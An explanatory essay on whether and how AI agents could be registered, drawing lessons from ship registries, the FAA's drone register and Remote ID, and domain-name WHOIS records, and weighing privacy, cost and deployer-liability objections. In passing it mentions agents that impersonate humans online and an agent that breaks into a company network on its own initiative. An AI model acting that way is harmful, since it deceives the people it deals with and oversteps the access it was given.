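A state that wants to act on a server abroad can give orders to a company under its jurisdiction. In 2013 American investigators got a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. The Act could help investigators learn who rented a server, but it deals with evidence and gives them no power to shut down an agent.

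The state could also break into the server, which is much more contentious. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job interviews, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from their computers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, but Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents. Governments still disagree about whether international law prohibits such intrusions. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no specific rule of sovereignty against remote cyber operations, while France said in 2019 that an intrusion into its systems could violate its sovereignty.

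A warship can board a stateless vessel on the high seas without entering any state's territory, but a government that shuts down a foreign server interferes with property on another state's soil. A right to "board" foreign servers would therefore go well beyond the right of visit, and states would probably have to agree to it by treaty.

### Sixty-two thousand ships and an unknown number of agents

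The world has roughly 62,000 ships above 1,000 gross tons. A new supertanker costs more than $100 million, and the *Bow Clipper* was in service for 30 years. A thorough survey costs little compared with the ship, and its results stay useful for some time.

Nobody has a comparable count of agents. In July 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700 per cent, according to Hadfield and colleagues. These figures don't show how many agents there are, because one agent can make thousands of requests. In 2025 the research firm IDC forecast 1.3 billion agents by 2028, or about 21,000 for every large ship. Any such number depends on what counts as one agent. Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system that can handle agents lasting anywhere from 20 milliseconds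 to 20 years.

If a registrar's staff spent ten minutes on each of 1.3 billion agents, they would need about 217 million hours, or a year's work from some 120,000 people. A registrar would have to either automate nearly all of its checks or register principals and let them keep lists of their own agents.

Copying makes agents even harder to count. A principal can clone an agent, give the clone new instructions and later merge the two. Hadfield and colleagues would have the system track each agent's genealogy and permissions through these changes. Registering principals instead would avoid much of this work but give up the "thick" identity that distinguishes one agent from another.

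Agents are also harder to detect. A coastguard can spot a tanker that isn't on any register, but an unregistered agent may pass for a person on a website. But software can record every instruction it receives, while a captain's logbook records less. An agent's misconduct may therefore be easier to reconstruct than a ship's, provided investigators know whose records to ask for.

### Drones: a well-filled register that struggled to identify anyone

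Drones are cheap, sell in large numbers and often belong to people who have never dealt with an aviation regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hurriedly created a drone register in December 2015, when many people were about to get drones for Christmas. It covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. Owners had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark the drone with a registration number. Those who failed to register faced penalties including up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*.

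In May 2017, after the model aircraft hobbyist John Taylor sued, a federal appeals court threw out the FAA's registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. The court relied on a 2012 law under which the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" (Justia, *Taylor v. Huerta*, 2017). Congress restored the rule later that year in a defence act, according to *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018), which rejected another of Taylor's challenges. An agency that began registering AI agents without clear authority from the legislature would risk the same interruption.

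The best compliance figures come from a 2020 study by the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises American government bodies. The study accompanies the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Hobbyists held 1.1 million registrations, and the FAA estimated that they owned 40 per cent more drones than that, a gap of 440,000. It attributed half the gap to hobbyists with several drones, who need only one number for all of them, and between a quarter and a half to people who hadn't registered. That makes 110,000 to 220,000 unregistered drones, or about 6 to 11 per cent of an estimated 1.94 million.

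The real figure is probably higher, because the FAA assumed that every commercial drone was registered. It had estimated sales of more than 600,000 in 2016 alone, but only about 400,000 were on the register in early 2020. Some of the drones sold may never have flown, but the FAA wasn't tracking non-compliance, so it couldn't say how many.

Even so, getting most owners to register was a fair achievement for a rule with light enforcement. The FAA usually advised unregistered owners and kept fines for serious cases, such as flying near crowds. It also used the register to send owners safety warnings during wildfires and major sporting events. But the study found that the register failed at its main purpose, connecting a drone to its owner, because a number on the side of a drone is little use to someone watching from the ground.

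The FAA's remedy was Remote ID, a rule it issued in 2021 and began to enforce fully in March 2024. Most drones that need registration must now use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifier, their position, and the position of their controls or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA can match the identifier to an owner, and it may give the owner's details to police.

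Drone owners have been slower to adopt Remote ID than to register. By April 2025, half of commercial registrations and 31 per cent of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study for the FAA. These figures don't show how many people broke the rule, because they count registrations rather than flights, and owners may fly without the equipment in approved areas.

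Someone also has to receive the signals. Two-thirds of the messages in ASSURE's study came from within a mile of its receivers, and the United States had no combined network of receivers. Congress's audit office, the GAO, interviewed police forces for *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) and found that they knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was building a system to give police the owners' details in real time but had no release date.

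An agent register could fail in the same way. Principals might register and their agents present credentials, but a victim would gain nothing if the shop didn't save the credential or the registrar took months to answer a request.

### Domain names: full coverage, doubtful owners

A domain name, such as example.com, has no physical form, costs about $10 a year and takes minutes to register. More than 370 million exist. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, sets the rules for endings such as .com, and competing registrars sell the names. Drake's identity registry for agents copies this structure.

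A drone can fly unregistered, but browsers can't find a site by its domain name until someone registers the name. The problem with domain registration is therefore false entries, not missing ones. Registrars compete on price and convenience, so one that requires proof of identity may lose customers.

In 2009 researchers at NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, checked about 1,400 domain registration records for ICANN. They tested whether the address worked, whether the named person was associated with it, and whether that person confirmed owning the domain name. 23 per cent of the records passed all three tests, and roughly twice as many met a slightly looser standard.

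Since ICANN tightened its contract with registrars in 2013, they have had to verify an email address or phone number, and an owner who ignores a registrar's questions about the record for more than 15 days can lose the name. By 2018, nearly all records had a working email address or phone number, according to ICANN's own checks. This is an improvement, but it means only that a message would reach someone. A fraudster can open an email account under any name, so an agent registrar that checked nothing else could contact the agents' principals without knowing who they were.

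Privacy law then changed who could see the records. Anyone could once look up a domain owner's name, address and phone number in a public directory called WHOIS, which helped fraud investigators but also spammers and stalkers. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, ICANN allowed registrars to hide personal details. The consulting firm Interisle found in 2021 that outsiders could not identify the owners of 86.5 per cent of domain names, up from 24 per cent before the change. It estimated that only about 11.5 per cent belonged to individuals whom the regulation protected. Registrars probably hid more than the regulation required because hiding everything costs less than working out which owners are protected.

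Investigators now have to request the hidden details. Since 2023 ICANN has run a service that forwards requests to participating registrars, but each registrar decides whether to disclose anything. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive goes further and calls for an answer to lawful requests within 72 hours.

### Which register is the closest match?

| Register | Size | Typical fee | Can the thing work unregistered? | Main weakness |
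|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | About 62,000 large ships | £153 for five years in Britain | Yes, but ports and insurers may refuse it | Lax registries and false flags |
| US drones | About 870,000 registrations in April 2025 | $5 for three years | Yes | Matching a drone in flight to its owner |
| Domain names | More than 370 million | About $10 a year | No | False or hidden owners |

Agents are currently most like drones, since the software runs whether or not anyone registers it. If banks, platforms and hosts refused unregistered agents, agents would become more like domain names, which have to be registered to work. More principals would then register, including more dishonest ones using false names.

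For routine registration, the domain-name system looks like a better model than ship registries. It handles hundreds of millions of entries automatically, lets owners change registrars without losing their names, and can move customers away from a registrar that fails. ICANN can also discipline registrars under their contracts. Since April 2024, those contracts have required registrars to act on evidence that a name is being used for phishing or malware.

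Shipping is a more useful model when nobody has ICANN's kind of authority over every registrar. ICANN has that authority because the domain endings it oversees depend on one shared technical system. Agents have no such system, and governments may each authorise their own registrars. If they do, a bank could use port state control methods to decide how far to trust a foreign registrar's credentials.

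An agent register could follow the simpler rule used for drones, under which a hobbyist registers once and a commercial operator registers each drone. Individuals would register themselves, and only agents that do business on a large scale would need separate entries.

### The case against registering agents

Even a register closed to the public would threaten privacy. If an agent had to show a traceable credential for every task, someone with access to the records could reconstruct its principal's private life. Hadfield and colleagues add that people might face more demands to prove that they aren't agents.

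Tyler Brennan, who owned a drone shop, made the surveillance argument in court, claiming that Remote ID amounted to constant tracking without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected this because drones "are virtually always flown in public", and noted that the rule doesn't provide for storing the data for later searches. Neither reason would apply well to agents, because much of what they do is private, and a register can help the victim of an old fraud only if somebody has kept records.

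Anonymity also protects people with good reasons to hide, such as a whistleblower whose agent contacts a journalist. A government that punishes its critics might control the registrar, and requiring a court order to identify an agent's principal would give little protection if the government controlled the courts too. Legislators could limit registration to agents that act for businesses and public bodies. That would protect most private life, although a fraudster could avoid registering by claiming that an agent was for personal use.

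A central register would also attract attackers. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An attacker who could issue credentials might do more damage than one who stole records. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites, created more than 500 false certificates, one of which was used to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. Cybernetica's security objections to Estonia's plan concern the agent's own credential, but a registrar's signing key would be more valuable to an attacker.

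Small developers would feel the cost of registration most. If audits and paperwork cost $20,000 a year, a company with a million customers would spend two cents on each, while one with 200 customers would spend $100. Large companies might welcome such a rule because it would keep out competitors. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against listening only to established companies about how they would like to be regulated. A low fee for small operators would help, but an expensive audit would still be a barrier.

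Perhaps the most damaging objection is that harmless principals would register and dangerous ones wouldn't. We can't test this with the drone figures, because nobody knows whether unregistered owners fly more dangerously than registered ones. Supporters of registration can answer that once most honest agents are registered, an unregistered one will look suspicious, as a car without plates does to the police. That answer works only for agents that need a bank or a shop, not for those that break into computers.

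### Holding deployers liable without a register

Opponents of registration can propose a simpler rule that whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does. The FTC already takes roughly this position. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said that existing consumer protection law covers agents and that it was too early for new laws. He objected to describing agents as if they were people, because doing so could help companies avoid blame. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

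Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will in practice need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. These logs could provide much of the evidence that a register's supporters want, and companies would hand them over only if an investigator needed them.

General legal principles support Ferguson's view. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems are legal objects everywhere the law has addressed the question. When an object causes harm, the law normally looks for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. But Alexander and colleagues expect this approach to become harder to maintain as AI systems act more independently and less predictably.

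Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony to a Senate subcommittee in which the law professor Paul Ohm argued that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a company's network on its own initiative, prosecutors may struggle to show that any person intended it.

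Article 25 of the EU's AI Act deals with the related problem of who is responsible when several companies have contributed to the same system. The company that develops a high-risk system is normally its "provider" and has the heaviest duties. Another company takes over those duties if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a retailer that bought a general-purpose assistant and set it to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would normally still have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out such uses.

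Article 25 allocates regulatory duties but doesn't itself entitle victims to compensation. They would have to claim under other law, such as the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Those rules let individuals claim for injury and certain kinds of damage, so they wouldn't help a wholesaler whose customer's agent failed to pay.

All these rules depend on knowing whom to hold responsible. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. An audit trail doesn't help a victim who doesn't know which company has it, and Article 25 can't move duties onto a retailer that nobody has identified. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation that includes OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, but that was possible because OpenAI had already come forward.

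Without a register, a victim can still ask a court to order a cloud host or payment company to identify its customer. That may be worth doing for a loss of $1 million, but probably not for the coffee wholesaler's $900, since the lawyer would cost more than the debt. A register would therefore help most in small disputes with principals who had given their real names. For principals who never register, liability would have to fall on someone else the victim could sue, such as a host that accepted an anonymous customer.

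### What pseudonyms would and wouldn't hide

The workshop design partly answers the privacy objection by giving an agent a different pseudonymous identifier for each business it deals with. Suppose an agent orders medicine, books a hotel and buys a political book. If the hotel is later defrauded, it can use a legal process to get the principal's name from the registry without involving the pharmacy's or bookshop's records.

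This is better than either a fully public register or none, but it has gaps. The three businesses could still connect their records if the agent gave each the same delivery address or payment card. The registry would also hold every principal's name, which a thief or a hostile government could obtain. Theft would be harder if one organisation held the names and another the identifiers, because an attacker would have to break into both. This split would be less effective against a government with power over both organisations.

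The rules for revealing a principal's name matter as much as the technology. If anyone could get a name by alleging harm, a company could use the process to identify its critics. If disclosure required a full lawsuit, the wholesaler would be no better off than without a register. A small-claims judge could decide such requests cheaply based on an unpaid invoice, and the principal could have a few days to pay or object before the registry released the name.
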